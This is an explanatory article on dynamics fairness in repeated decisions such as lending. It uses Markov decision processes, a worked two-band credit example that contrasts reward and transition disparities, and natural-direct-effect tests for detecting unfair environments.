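# Dynamics fairness in sequential decision-making: telling gaps caused by rewards from gaps caused by transitions

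## Repeated decisions and the usual fairness tests

Dynamics fairness is a concept in algorithmic fairness that applies where an organisation repeatedly makes decisions about the same people, such as a bank that lends every year or a clinic that treats chronic patients. An environment has dynamics fairness if neither the benefit people receive from a decision nor the situation they are in afterwards depends directly on their social group. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *What Hides behind Unfairness?* to separate the inequality that an environment produces from both the inequality that decision-makers cause and the inequality that groups carry with them from the past.

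Much of the earlier work measured fairness in a single round of decisions. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) call this static fairness in their survey, *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, because it assumes a constant environment. A lender's applicants change, however, because borrowers return the next year with better records if they repaid and worse ones if they defaulted. A gap between groups this year may therefore be partly the result of last year's approvals.

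### A lender who meets the same applicants every year

Suppose a lender sees the same people each January. Each applicant has a *state*, meaning whatever describes her when the lender decides. Here the state is a credit band, high or low. The lender makes a *decision* to approve or refuse. The lender's *policy* is the rule that turns a state, and sometimes group membership, into a decision. A policy can involve chance, such as approving half of the low band at random.

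A year later the applicant returns, perhaps in a different band. The *transition* is the probability of each next state, given the present state and the decision. A low-band applicant who gets a loan might have a 40% chance of climbing to the high band and a 60% chance of staying where she is; without a loan she might stay for certain. Each round also yields a *reward*, a number for the benefit that somebody receives in that round. Rewards added up over the years make the *return*, which usually gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return is

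$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots$$

A reward of 100 every year with $\gamma = 0.9$ contributes 100, then 90, then 81 and so on, for a total of 1,000. With $\gamma$ close to 0, the return is little more than this year's reward. So $\gamma$ determines how much a slowly growing gap between two groups counts.

These parts make up a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of decisions, the transition probabilities, the rewards, a starting distribution (the share of people in each state in the first year) and the discount factor. The policy is not part of the process, because the lender chooses it. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and decision. So if a default four years ago still holds an applicant back, her credit band alone is not enough to describe her state, and the modeller has to add the old default to it.

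Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, built a process of this kind for loans. Its state summarizes the bank's evidence about an applicant in two numbers, roughly a count of repayments and a count of defaults. Each repayment or default adds one to the corresponding number. A refusal also adds something to the default count, even though it gives the bank no new evidence, because a refused applicant may turn to more expensive credit and become less able to repay later.

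To compare two groups, Deng and colleagues give each group its own Markov decision process, and Chi, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, do the same. Both processes have the same states and the same decisions, so "low band" and "approve" mean the same thing on either side. The starting distribution $\mu_g$, the rewards $R_g$ and the transitions $P_g$ may differ by group $g$, and so may the policy $\pi_g$. The expected return of group $g$ is

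$$J_g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_g(s_t,a_t)\right], \quad s_0\sim\mu_g,\;\; a_t\sim\pi_g(\cdot\mid s_t),\;\; s_{t+1}\sim P_g(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the decision in year $t$. The *return gap* between groups A and B is $J_A - J_B$; Deng and colleagues call it the well-being gap.

An ordinary Markov decision process keeps the same transition probabilities whatever policy the lender adopts. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Simulating Eutopia*. In their lending simulator, members of a group that the lender keeps refusing gradually stop applying, so the policy changes who applies as well as who gets a loan.

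### Whose reward

The lender's profit and the applicant's welfare are different quantities, even when one event changes both. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), a repaid loan earns the bank $u_+$ and raises the borrower's credit score by $c_+$. A default changes the bank's profit by $u_-$ and the score by $c_-$, both of which are negative. If an applicant repays with probability $\rho$, the bank's expected profit is $u_+\rho + u_-(1-\rho)$ and the expected change in the applicant's score is $c_+\rho + c_-(1-\rho)$.

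The two break-even points can differ. Suppose the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even at $\rho = 0.8$. If the borrower's score rises by 50 points on repayment and falls by 100 on default, the borrower breaks even at $\rho = 2/3$. An applicant with a 70% chance of repaying would then gain 5 points on average from a loan on which the bank expects to lose money. If the bank instead lost only 1 on a default, it would expect to profit from lending to applicants with a 60% chance of repaying, whose scores would fall by 10 points on average.

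Researchers also disagree about how to measure outcomes for the applicant. Wen and colleagues give the applicant a reward of 1 for a loan offer and 0 for a refusal, and keep this separate from the bank's reward, which is expected profit minus a penalty for risk. Palit and colleagues measure wealth, which grows when a borrower repays and otherwise stays the same. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, measure the change in a person's qualifications from one state to the next. A default harms the borrower in Liu and colleagues' model but leaves her no worse off in Palit and colleagues' simulator. Under Wen and colleagues' measure, she receives a reward of 1 for the year of the default because she got the loan.

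The meaning of a "fair return" depends on what the reward measures. If the reward is the lender's profit, equal returns mean that the lender earns as much from one group as from the other, even if one group grows poorer. The groups prosper equally, however much the lender earns, only when the reward is the applicants' wealth. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own criterion, return parity, which requires roughly equal expected returns for the two groups. In a recommender system, return parity could mean similar long-run satisfaction among users of each group. In predictive policing, where a model forecasts the location of crimes, it could mean that the ratio of crimes officers discover to crimes the model predicted is similar for each group.

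Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, go further and distinguish three parties: the decision-maker, the people subject to the decision, and a social planner who judges how benefits fall across groups. A lending model studied by Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, shows why this distinction matters in practice. The lender's loss counts both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals, and they found that its results can improve over time because applicants have become *less* creditworthy. This can happen because near-certain defaulters are easy to classify correctly. If the lender reported only its own loss, the decline in creditworthiness would appear as an improvement.

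### Three tests on one table of approvals

A *single-step test* is a fairness test that an auditor can compute from one round of decisions. In one example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In both groups, 90% of the high band and 40% of the low band would repay a loan. The lender approves everyone in the high band and nobody in the low band.

| Group | Credit band | Applicants | Approved | Would repay | Approved and would repay |
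|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 80 | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| A | Low | 20 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| B | High | 40 | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| B | Low | 60 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires equal approval rates across groups. The lender approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, so the policy fails by 40 percentage points.

*Equality of opportunity* requires equal approval rates among those who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* to fix two faults in demographic parity. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving sound applicants in one group and unsound ones in the other, as long as the approval rates match. If repayment rates differ between groups, even a lender with perfect foresight can't satisfy demographic parity by approving exactly those who will repay. In the table, 72 of the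 80 people in group A who would repay get a loan (90%), compared with 36 of 60 in group B (60%), so the policy fails this test too, by 30 percentage points.

*Equal treatment in the same state* requires the same chance of approval for people in the same band, whatever their group. The policy passes this test because, in both groups, it approves everyone in the high band and no one in the low band. The idea goes back to Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), who argued in *Fairness Through Awareness* that a decision-maker should treat similar individuals similarly. Their more general rule starts from a measure of how far apart two people are for the task at hand, and allows their chances of each outcome to differ by no more than that distance. Two people in the same state are at distance zero, so their chances must match. Most of the dispute is then about the measure, and about whether two people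 in the same credit band really are alike. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to be public and open to challenge, and suggested that a regulator might set it.

With this table, the lender can pass all three tests at once only by ignoring the credit band. Suppose it approves a share $h$ of the high band and a share $l$ of the low band, the same in both groups. Demographic parity then requires $0.8h + 0.2l = 0.4h + 0.6l$, and equality of opportunity requires $0.9h + 0.1l = 0.6h + 0.4l$. Each holds only if $h = l$. If the lender does use the band, it can satisfy demographic parity or equality of opportunity only by treating people in the same band differently. If it leaves group A's approvals as they are, demographic parity requires approving 40 randomly chosen people from group B's low band, and equality of opportunity requires approving 45.

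A real lender would not have all the information in the last two columns of the table, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. This problem is known as selective labels. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not involve repayment. Equality of opportunity is affected, and an auditor who measures it only on approved applicants will always find a gap of zero, because every repayer in that sample received a loan.

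Both group-rate tests also rest on an assumption about what applicants value, namely that every refusal counted has the same cost. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* assigns a fixed cost to each refused applicant and compares the average cost across groups. With a cost of 1, the averages in the table are 0.2 for group A and 0.6 for group B, and the difference of 0.4 is the demographic parity gap. If only refused applicants who would have repaid bear the cost, the averages are 0.08 and 0.24. This second comparison is a variant of equality of opportunity that divides by the whole group instead of by the repayers. Gupta and colleagues object that refusing a qualified applicant can do far more damage to someone with few alternatives, so equal approval rates among repayers do not guarantee equal benefit.

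### Four places where a group difference can enter

In the model above, group membership can make a difference at four points. A *starting disparity* is a difference in the groups' states when the process begins, such as the 80 high-band applicants in group A against 40 in group B. A *reward disparity* is a difference in the rewards that people in the same band get from the same decision. For example, the same loan might leave a borrower in group B with less money because she pays higher fees. A *transition disparity* is a difference in the chances that people in the same band, given the same decision, have of reaching the next states, as when a loan lifts 40% of low-band borrowers in group A into the high band but only 20% of those in group B. A *decision disparity* is a difference in how the policy treats the groups, such as a lower bar for one of them.

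Equal treatment in the same state depends only on the policy, so it detects only decision disparities. Demographic parity and equality of opportunity depend on both the policy and the mix of states in each group, and they do not separate the two. In the table, the lender had no decision disparity, and both gaps came entirely from the bands in which applicants started. Equality of opportunity also depends on who would repay, but it uses repayment only to select whom to compare. None of the three tests measures what a loan is worth to the borrower or how it affects her state next year.

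Running the tests again every January gives limited help in finding the cause of a gap. If borrowers in group B climb more slowly, fewer of them will be in the high band next year, and the demographic parity gap will widen. But next year's table will look just like the table of a population that began further apart. Hardt and colleagues proved a related limit for any test that uses only decisions, group membership and outcomes, as demographic parity and equality of opportunity do. Different causal structures can produce identical statistics, and these tests cannot then tell them apart, even when the structures call for different judgements about fairness. Knowing the cause still matters when a single-step test is passed, because Liu and colleagues showed that enforcing such a test can leave the disadvantaged group worse off.

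Deng and colleagues' definition of dynamics fairness covers two of the four sources, rewards and transitions, together. A lending market lacks dynamics fairness if borrowers in group B gain less from the same loan, or if they gain just as much but climb more slowly afterwards. Finding that a market lacks it therefore does not show which of the two sources is responsible, and the remedy depends on which it is. Deng and colleagues observe that a policy that brings both groups to the same states will still leave a return gap if the rewards in those states favour one group.

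## The same gap from two different causes: a worked example

A model with two states is enough to separate a reward disparity from a transition disparity. The states are the lender's two credit bands, Low and High, and everyone in groups A and B starts in Low. The reward is the applicant's benefit, not the lender's profit. It is 1 for each year in High, perhaps because she borrows more cheaply, and 0 for each year in Low. The discount factor is 0.8. Each year, an applicant in High falls to Low with probability 0.25 in both groups. An applicant in Low rises to High with probability $u$, which is 0.25 for group A.

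The lender approves every application from both groups every year. This rules out a decision disparity, which could otherwise be mistaken for a transition disparity. Suppose a loan gives anyone in Low a 0.25 chance of rising and a refusal leaves them there. If the lender approved only 40% of group B's applicants in Low, B's probability of rising would fall to 0.10, even though loans and refusals had the same effects in both groups. When the lender approves everyone, any difference in $u$ must come from the environment. Every year, the lender also satisfies demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equal treatment in the same state.

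Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) studied a similar model in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*. People in their model are either qualified or unqualified, and their chance of being qualified at the next step depends on their group, their current state and the decision they receive. The main difference from this example is that the lender cannot see who is qualified and has to infer it from a feature such as a credit score.

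### From a rise probability to a return

Write $V_L$ for the expected return of someone who starts in Low and $V_H$ for that of someone who starts in High. Each equals this year's reward plus 0.8 times the expected return from wherever she is next year:

$$V_L = 0 + 0.8\,[\,u V_H + (1-u)V_L\,], \qquad V_H = 1 + 0.8\,[\,0.75\,V_H + 0.25\,V_L\,].$$

The second equation simplifies to $V_H = 2.5 + 0.5\,V_L$. Putting that into the first gives $(0.2 + 0.8u)V_L = 2u + 0.4u V_L$, and so

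$$V_L = \frac{2u}{0.2+0.4u} = \frac{4u}{0.4 + 0.8u}.$$

For group A, with $u = 0.25$, the return from Low is $1/0.6 = 1.667$.

The return grows more slowly than $u$. Quadrupling the rise probability from 0.25 to 1 only doubles the return, to 3.333, because rising sooner shortens the time people spend in Low but doesn't make them less likely to fall back. Cutting $u$ also lowers the return less than proportionally, since someone who fails to rise this year can still rise next year.

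### Two ways to halve B's return

*World T* has a transition disparity. High is worth 1 a year for both groups, but someone in group B rises from Low with probability 0.10 instead of 0.25. Her return is $0.4/0.48 = 0.833$.

In *World R*, the disparity is in the rewards. Members of group B move between the bands exactly as members of A do, but they receive a reward of only 0.5 for a year in High, perhaps because they pay higher fees on the same loans. Halving every reward halves the return, so group B's return is again 0.833.

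The return gap is therefore $1.667 - 0.833 = 0.833$ in both worlds. A formula that Chi and colleagues use helps show why. It uses the *state visitation distribution*, the discounted share of time that a group spends in each state. The expected return is the average reward over that distribution, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 5 here. Group A's discounted share of time in High is one third, so its return is $5 \times \tfrac13 \times 1$. In World T, group B spends half as much discounted time in High as A does, so its return is $5 \times \tfrac16 \times 1$. In World R, B spends as much discounted time in High as A but gets half the reward there, so its return is $5 \times \tfrac13 \times 0.5$.

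The match is exact only at this discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the gap is 0.185 in World T and 0.167 in World R; at $\gamma = 0.95$ it is 4.08 and 4.52. The slower climb in World T has most of its effect early, while the lower reward in World R has more effect as more of group B reaches High. World R therefore has the larger gap when later years get more weight.

### What the yearly records would show

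The two worlds look different to anyone who can see both the bands and the rewards.

| Year | A in High, both worlds | B in High, World T | B in High, World R | B's average reward, World T | B's average reward, World R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 16.5% | 37.5% | 0.165 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 43.8% | 20.7% | 43.8% | 0.207 | 0.219 |
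| 5 | 46.9% | 23.5% | 46.9% | 0.235 | 0.234 |
| Long run | 50% | 28.6% | 50% | 0.286 | 0.250 |

In the long run, as many people rise each year as fall, so the share in High is $u/(u + 0.25)$. In World T, half of group A ends up in High but only 29% of group B. In World R, half of each group ends up there.

An auditor who has only each group's average reward might not be able to tell the worlds apart. In year 5, group B's average reward differs by less than 0.001 between them. The trend is also hard to interpret. In World T, the yearly gap in average rewards peaks at 0.234 in year 5 and then gradually falls to 0.214, even though neither the lender nor the environment has changed.

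In World R, comparing rewards within each band reveals the disparity as soon as anyone reaches High, because members of A get 1 there and members of B get 0.5. In World T, the same comparison shows no difference in any year, because everyone gets 1 for a year in High and 0 for a year in Low. To find the transition disparity, the auditor has to follow people from one year to the next and see that 25 of every 100 low-band members of A have moved up, compared with 10 of every 100 in B. Deng and colleagues measure both kinds of difference with natural direct effects, which compare groups while holding state and decision fixed. An auditor who looked only at which bands people were in would miss the reward disparity in World R every year.

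### What each remedy does

Suppose a one-off debt relief programme lifts everyone in both groups into High before the first year. Group A's return becomes $2.5 + 0.5 \times 1.667 = 3.333$. Group B's becomes 2.917 in World T and 1.667 in World R.

| Remedy | Return gap, World T | Return gap, World R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Start both groups in High | 0.417 | 1.667 |
| Raise B's rise probability to 0.25 | 0 | 0.833 (already 0.25) |
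| Make High worth 1 to B | 0.833 (already 1) | 0 |
| Raise B's rise probability to 1 | −1.667 (B ahead) | 0 |

The programme halves the gap in World T and doubles it in World R. In World T, the groups differ only in how they leave Low, so starting everyone in High prevents any gap for the first two years. After that, people who have fallen to Low return to High at different rates in the two groups, and the shares in High approach 50% and 29%, as before. In World R, the groups differ only in the reward they receive in High, so starting there exposes everyone to that difference from the first year.

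Raising B's rise probability to 0.25, for instance by giving borrowers more support after the loan, removes the gap in World T. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar effect in their model. Whenever the long-run outcome is unique, raising any of a group's chances of becoming or staying qualified increases the share of the group that is qualified in the long run.

In World R, B's rise probability is already 0.25. To match A's return by faster climbing alone, it would have to satisfy $0.5 \times 4u/(0.4+0.8u) = 1.667$, which gives $u = 1$. Every member of B in Low would then have to rise the next year, and in the long run 80% of group B would be in High, against 50% of group A. The returns would match only because B's members spent more time in High, where they would still be paid half as much as A's members.

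World R is also the worst case this remedy can handle. If High were worth 0.49 to group B instead of 0.5, no rise probability would be large enough to close the gap. Even if members of B rose at the first opportunity and never fell again, High would have to be worth at least 0.417 to them. Chi and colleagues reach the same conclusion from an upper bound on the return gap, which has one term each for the differences in rewards, policies and state visitation. Changing the policy can shrink the last two terms but not the first, so return parity may be impossible if rewards differ drastically.

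Conversely, money alone could close the gap in World T, but High would have to be worth 2 a year to members of B, twice what it is worth to members of A. Even then, only 29% of B's members would be in High.

Some remedies close the gap in both worlds without removing its cause. One is to give group B alone a head start. In World R, starting all of B in High and all of A in Low makes the returns exactly equal, at 1.667 each. In World T, it is enough to start 40% of B in High. But B's early advantage fades. In World R, B's average reward is higher than A's for two years and lower in every year after that. Recalculating the gap ten years on, with that year as the new starting point, would give about 1.07 in World T and 1.25 in World R, both larger than the gap the head start was meant to close.

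Another option is a flat payment of 0.167 a year to every member of B, regardless of band. This adds 0.833 to B's return in either world. But it doesn't change the disparity, so it has to continue for as long as the disparity does. B still climbs more slowly in one world and still gets less from the same band in the other.

The lender could also close the gap by holding group A back. If refused applicants never rise, approving only 40% of A's low band cuts A's rise probability to 0.10 and its return to 0.833. The groups are then equal in both worlds, but nobody in B has gained anything. Holding A back would not be enough if low-band members of A rose with probability 0.15 without a loan. At least 37.5% of A would then be in High in the long run, however few loans the lender made to them, while B in World T could never exceed 29%. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for policies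 that approve everyone above a score threshold. If the groups' transitions differ too much, no such policy leads to equal qualification rates, even with a separate threshold for each group. They suggest changing the transitions instead, by supporting people after they are accepted or refused.

The two causes need different repairs because a group's return depends on both how much time it spends in High and the reward it receives there, and in each case the groups differ in only one of these. Correcting that difference closes the gap and leaves the groups alike in every respect. Changing the other factor can sometimes equalise the returns, but only by making the groups unequal where they had been equal.

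### Income across generations

American income data show a pattern close to World T, with a generation in place of a year. In *Race and Economic Opportunity in the United States*, Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2018) linked census and tax records for about 20 million children born between 1978 and 1983. They model the average income rank of a group's children as $\alpha + \beta \times$ the average rank of their parents. The two-band example has the same form, with next year's share in High equal to $u + (0.75 - u) \times$ this year's share. The average rank and the share in High each settle at the intercept divided by one minus the slope, wherever they start.

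If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were the same for every racial group, the only gap would be the one the groups started with, and it would fade quickly. With the observed slope of about 0.35, it would fall to 35% of its original size after one generation and 12% after two. The gap between white and Hispanic Americans does seem to be closing in this way. It was 22 percentiles among the parents and 10 among their children, and its long-run level under the model is 6.

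Black children, by contrast, end up about 13 percentiles below white children whose parents had the same income, at every level of parental income. If those rates of mobility continued, the overall gap between the two groups would settle at 19 percentiles, very near the gap observed among the children. Chetty and colleagues conclude that temporary cash transfers are not enough to reduce the disparity, because incomes would eventually return to the same long-run levels. Opportunity Insights, the research group that publishes the study's data, adds that such policies can still narrow racial gaps at a given time. Lifting both groups into High in World T has much the same effect.

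The parallel with World T is not exact, because the study compares children by their parents' income without holding fixed how schools, employers or courts treated them. Some of the 13 percentiles could therefore be decision disparity. The 19 percentiles would also follow if mobility stayed constant, but it has changed over time. Chetty, Dobbie and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Opportunity*, found that the earnings gap between white and Black children from low-income families shrank by 30% between the 1978 and 1992 birth cohorts.

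### Pay within jobs and access to jobs

Pay records are a rough counterpart to World R if we treat a worker's job as her state and her pay as the reward. *Immigrant–native pay gap driven by lack of access to high-paying jobs* (Hermansen, Penner and colleagues, 2025) compares the annual earnings of immigrants and natives in nine countries, adjusting for age, education, sex and region. It then repeats the comparison among people with the same occupation in the same workplace.

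| Country | Immigrants' pay relative to natives | Within the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | −20.3% | −3.4% |
| France | −18.9% | −6.7% |
| United States | −10.6% | −3.4% |
| Sweden | −7.0% | +1.2% |

Norway and France have similar overall gaps, but the part that remains within jobs is about twice as large in France, so equal pay for the same job would reduce the gap more there. In Sweden it would not help immigrants on average, since they earn slightly more than natives in the same job. Across the nine countries, about a quarter of the gap remains within jobs. According to IESE Insight's *Why immigrants earn 18% less than natives*, the researchers advise governments to prioritize immigrants' access to better-paying jobs through, for example, language training and the recognition of foreign qualifications.

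The within-job figures rest on fewer people, about 131,000 of 765,000 in the French data, so the split is less certain than the totals. The larger part of the gap, which is due to which jobs immigrants hold, does not correspond to World T alone. Immigrants may have started in worse jobs, they may move up more slowly from the same jobs, or employers may turn them down more often. A comparison of who holds which job at one time is consistent with all three explanations.

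## Testing whether the environment treats groups differently

To distinguish between those three explanations, a researcher would have to follow workers over time and compare immigrants and natives who held the same job and received the same decision from an employer. Deng and colleagues based their test for dynamics fairness on this kind of comparison. They define fairness in terms of cause and effect, then derive a number that an auditor can estimate from records.

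### The causal diagram

The diagram of a single year has five variables: the group $Z$, the present state $S$, the decision, the reward $R$ and the next state $S'$. An arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. The state affects the decision, and the state and decision affect the reward and the next state. The group can have an arrow to any of the other four variables.

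| Arrow from group $Z$ to | Source of the difference | Allowed under dynamics fairness? |
|---|---|---|
| Present state $S$ | Starting disparity, plus the effects of earlier years | Yes |
| Decision | Decision disparity | Yes |
| Reward $R$ | Reward disparity | No |
| Next state $S'$ | Transition disparity | No |

An environment has dynamics fairness if there is no arrow from $Z$ to $R$ or from $Z$ to $S'$. Group membership can still affect the reward indirectly. Suppose group A starts in High and group B in Low, but people in the same band get the same rewards and have the same chances of moving. A's members then receive more this year, but only because of their band. Deng and colleagues would call this environment fair and attribute the gap to history.

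The arrow from group to present state combines several causes. In World T, for example, B's slower climb in the first year is a transition disparity, but by the second year its effect is part of the difference in present states.

### Changing the group and nothing else

An auditor's records of people do not show the arrows. Deng and colleagues look for the two forbidden arrows with the *natural direct effect*, the expected change in an outcome if only group membership changed and the state and decision stayed the same. The concept comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001). One of Pearl's examples is discrimination in hiring, for which he cites a 1996 ruling by a US appeals court. The court held that the central question in such cases is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else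 had been the same.

Write $R(z,s,a)$ for the reward a person would get if she belonged to group $z$, were in state $s$ and received decision $a$. Let $z_0$ be the reference group, and let $s^*$ and $a^*$ be the state and decision a person would have as a member of it. The natural direct effect on the reward of changing the group to $z_1$ is

$$\text{NDE}_{z_0,z_1}(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(z_1,s^*,a^*) - R(z_0,s^*,a^*)\right].$$

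The effect on the next state has the same form, with $S'$ in place of $R$.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that changing someone's race or sex is usually impossible in reality, but the effect also has a more practical reading. In Pearl's hiring example, it is how much the hiring of men would change if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. In lending, it is the change for group B if its members kept their present bands and loans but got the rewards, or the chances of moving, that members of A have.

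Pearl contrasts the natural effect with the *controlled direct effect*, which compares the groups when everyone is placed in the same chosen state. In World R, the controlled direct effect on the reward is 0.5 in High and 0 in Low. The natural effect is the average of these two values, weighted by the share of the reference group in each state.

### Estimating the effect from records

Nobody's record contains the reward she would have received as a member of the other group. Deng and colleagues show that, if their diagram is right, the auditor can use other people's records instead:

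$$\text{NDE}_{z_0,z_1}(R) = \sum_{s,a}\Big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid z_1,s,a] - \mathbb{E}[R\mid z_0,s,a]\Big)\,P(s,a\mid z_0).$$

For each combination of state and decision, the auditor subtracts the reference group's average reward from group $z_1$'s average reward. She then weights each difference by the share of the reference group with that combination and adds up the results. She compares average next states in the same way, which requires representing each state as a number.

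The derivation assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the reward and the person's group, state or decision. If that holds, a person's band gives no information about unrecorded factors that would have affected her reward in the other group, so the average over imagined rewards reduces to an average over states and decisions. The assumption also lets the auditor use the rewards that members of A receive in a given band after a given decision to estimate what members of B would receive in the same band after the same decision if they belonged to A. An unrecorded factor, such as family wealth, could make this estimate wrong. The formula does not require the reward to follow a particular equation, such as a linear one.

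Deng and colleagues consider an environment to violate dynamics fairness if the natural direct effect on either the reward or the next state is not zero.

### The two worlds under the test

In the two-band example, the lender approves everyone, so there is only one decision and the auditor compares the groups only within each band. If B is the reference group and the next state is 1 for High and 0 for Low, the effect on the next state is a change in the share of B's members who are in High a year later.

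In World T, 71.4% of B's members are in Low in the long run and 28.6% in High. The groups' chances of rising from Low differ by 0.15, and their chances of staying in High are the same. The effect on the next state is therefore

$$0.714 \times 0.15 + 0.286 \times 0 = 0.107.$$

If for one year B's members had A's chances of moving, about 11 more of every 100 would be in High the next year. The effect on the reward is zero because World T has no reward disparity.

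In World R, half of B's members are in High in the long run, so the effect on the reward is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.25$. The effect on the next state is zero.

The results depend on when the auditor collects her records, because B's members change bands over time.

| Year | World T: effect on next state | World R: effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.125 |
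| 3 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.115 | 0.234 |
| Long run | 0.107 | 0.250 |

In World T, the effect is largest in the first year, when all of B is in Low, and shrinks as some members leave Low. In World R, the effect is zero in the first year because nobody has reached High, the only band where rewards differ. An auditor who tested World R only in that year would find no violation on either outcome, even though the difference in rewards existed from the start.

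The effects also depend on the reference group. With A as the reference in World T, the long-run effect on the next state is $-0.075$, because only half of A's members are in Low, where the groups' chances differ. The size of an effect also doesn't show how much it adds to the return gap. World R's long-run effect of 0.25 is more than twice World T's 0.107, but the return gap is 0.833 in both. World R's effect is a difference in this year's reward, while World T's is a difference in next year's band, which affects rewards for years afterwards. Deng and colleagues also use natural effects to divide the return gap, but that takes further steps.

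### Detection in simulated environments

Deng and colleagues checked the formula in two simulated environments adapted from ML-fairness-gym, a set of simulations for studying the long-term effects of decisions. In the allocation environment, an agency divides resources between two sites where incidents such as rat infestations occur. Each site's state is its incident rate, which falls by a fixed amount if the agency deals with more than half of the site's incidents and rises otherwise. The reward for each site is negative, penalizing both the incidents the agency missed and the resources it used.

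In the lending environment, each group's state is its distribution over five credit scores, and the bank sets a loan threshold for each group. Repayment moves a fixed share of the group to a higher score, and a default moves the same share to a lower one. The reward is the bank's interest income minus its losses on defaults, so a non-zero effect on the reward means that the bank earns more from one group than from the other in the same state and under the same threshold. It does not show whether borrowers in one group gain more from their loans, which was the question in World R.

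In both environments, the two groups started in the same state. For the reward test, Deng and colleagues kept the transitions equal and gave each group one of eight levels of reward advantage, which produced an eight-by-eight grid of 64 environments. The next-state test used another grid of 64, with equal rewards and varying transitions. The groups had equal advantages only in the eight environments on each grid's diagonal, so the other 56 in each grid violated dynamics fairness.

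Heatmaps of the estimates show zero in white, an advantage for the second group in red and a disadvantage in blue. In the allocation environment, the diagonals were close to white, and the colours grew darker as the groups' advantages moved further apart. The formula also detected the violations in the lending environment. So the estimates had the right sign and grew with the size of the disparity, for both rewards and transitions.

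These were favourable conditions for the test. The simulations gave one group an overall advantage, so disparities in different states were unlikely to offset each other. Deng and colleagues also knew which environments were fair and could check that the white cells were in the right places, whereas an auditor of a real lender has only the estimate.

That estimate will almost never be exactly zero, even in a fair environment, because it comes from a limited number of people. Deng and colleagues set no threshold for how far from zero it must be to indicate a disparity. A common approach is to compare the estimate with its standard error, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample. Suppose an auditor in World T follows 100 low-band applicants from each group, and 25 members of A and 10 members of B rise. The difference of 15 percentage points is 2.8 times its standard error,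 which is good evidence of a real disparity. With 20 applicants from each group, of whom 5 and 2 rise, the difference is still 15 points but only 1.3 times its standard error, and it could easily be due to chance.

### Why a zero does not prove fairness

If group membership has no direct arrow to the reward, then $R(z,s,a)$ is the same for both groups in every state and after every decision, so every difference in the formula is zero, and so is their average. A non-zero average therefore proves that there is an arrow. But the average can also be zero when the differences behind it are not, so a zero average doesn't rule out an arrow. Plecko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, call a measure *admissible* if it is always zero when the causal link in question is absent. The natural direct effect is admissible, but this doesn't guarantee that it will detect every link.

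The distinction matters if someone acts on the result. Deng and colleagues' planning algorithm, InsightFair, treats the groups alike once it has classified the environment as fair and the groups' states are close. A false zero could therefore cause it not to compensate a group that the environment disadvantages.

**Opposite effects can cancel.** Plecko and Bareinboim give the example of a company whose hiring rule uses the applicant's sex. Women are 20 percentage points less likely than men to get the job among younger applicants, and 20 points more likely among older applicants. If half of the applicants are young, the natural direct effect of sex on hiring is zero, even though the company discriminates against younger women and older men.

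The same can happen with credit bands. Suppose members of B rise from Low with probability 0.25 and fall from High with probability 0.25, while for members of A both probabilities are 0.40. A has an advantage of 0.15 in Low and a disadvantage of 0.15 in High. In the long run, half of B is in each band, and the effect on the next state is

$$0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times (-0.15) = 0.$$

In this case, the groups also end up with the same long-run shares in High, so an auditor with only late records finds nothing wrong by either measure. Yet if everyone starts in Low and a year in High is worth 1 to both groups, A's return is 1.905 and B's is 1.667, because A's members reach High sooner. The auditor would have found the disparity in first-year records, where the effect is 0.15. In World R, though, the test failed only in the first year. So an auditor can't rely on early or late records alone.

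The remedy is to report the difference in each state before averaging. Plecko and Bareinboim call one admissible measure more *powerful* than another if it detects everything the other does. They build more powerful measures by looking at narrower groups of people. In their hiring example, separate results for younger and older applicants would reveal the discrimination.

Separate comparisons are simple with two bands but harder with a continuous credit score, because few people have exactly the same score. *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to compare groups in this case. For each group, the method fits a smooth curve that predicts the average outcome in every state, with a margin of error around it. It shows where the groups differ by reporting a difference only at states where the two curves are further apart than the two margins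 combined. The theory also covers data in which later observations depend on earlier ones, as when a lender's past decisions determine whom it sees next.

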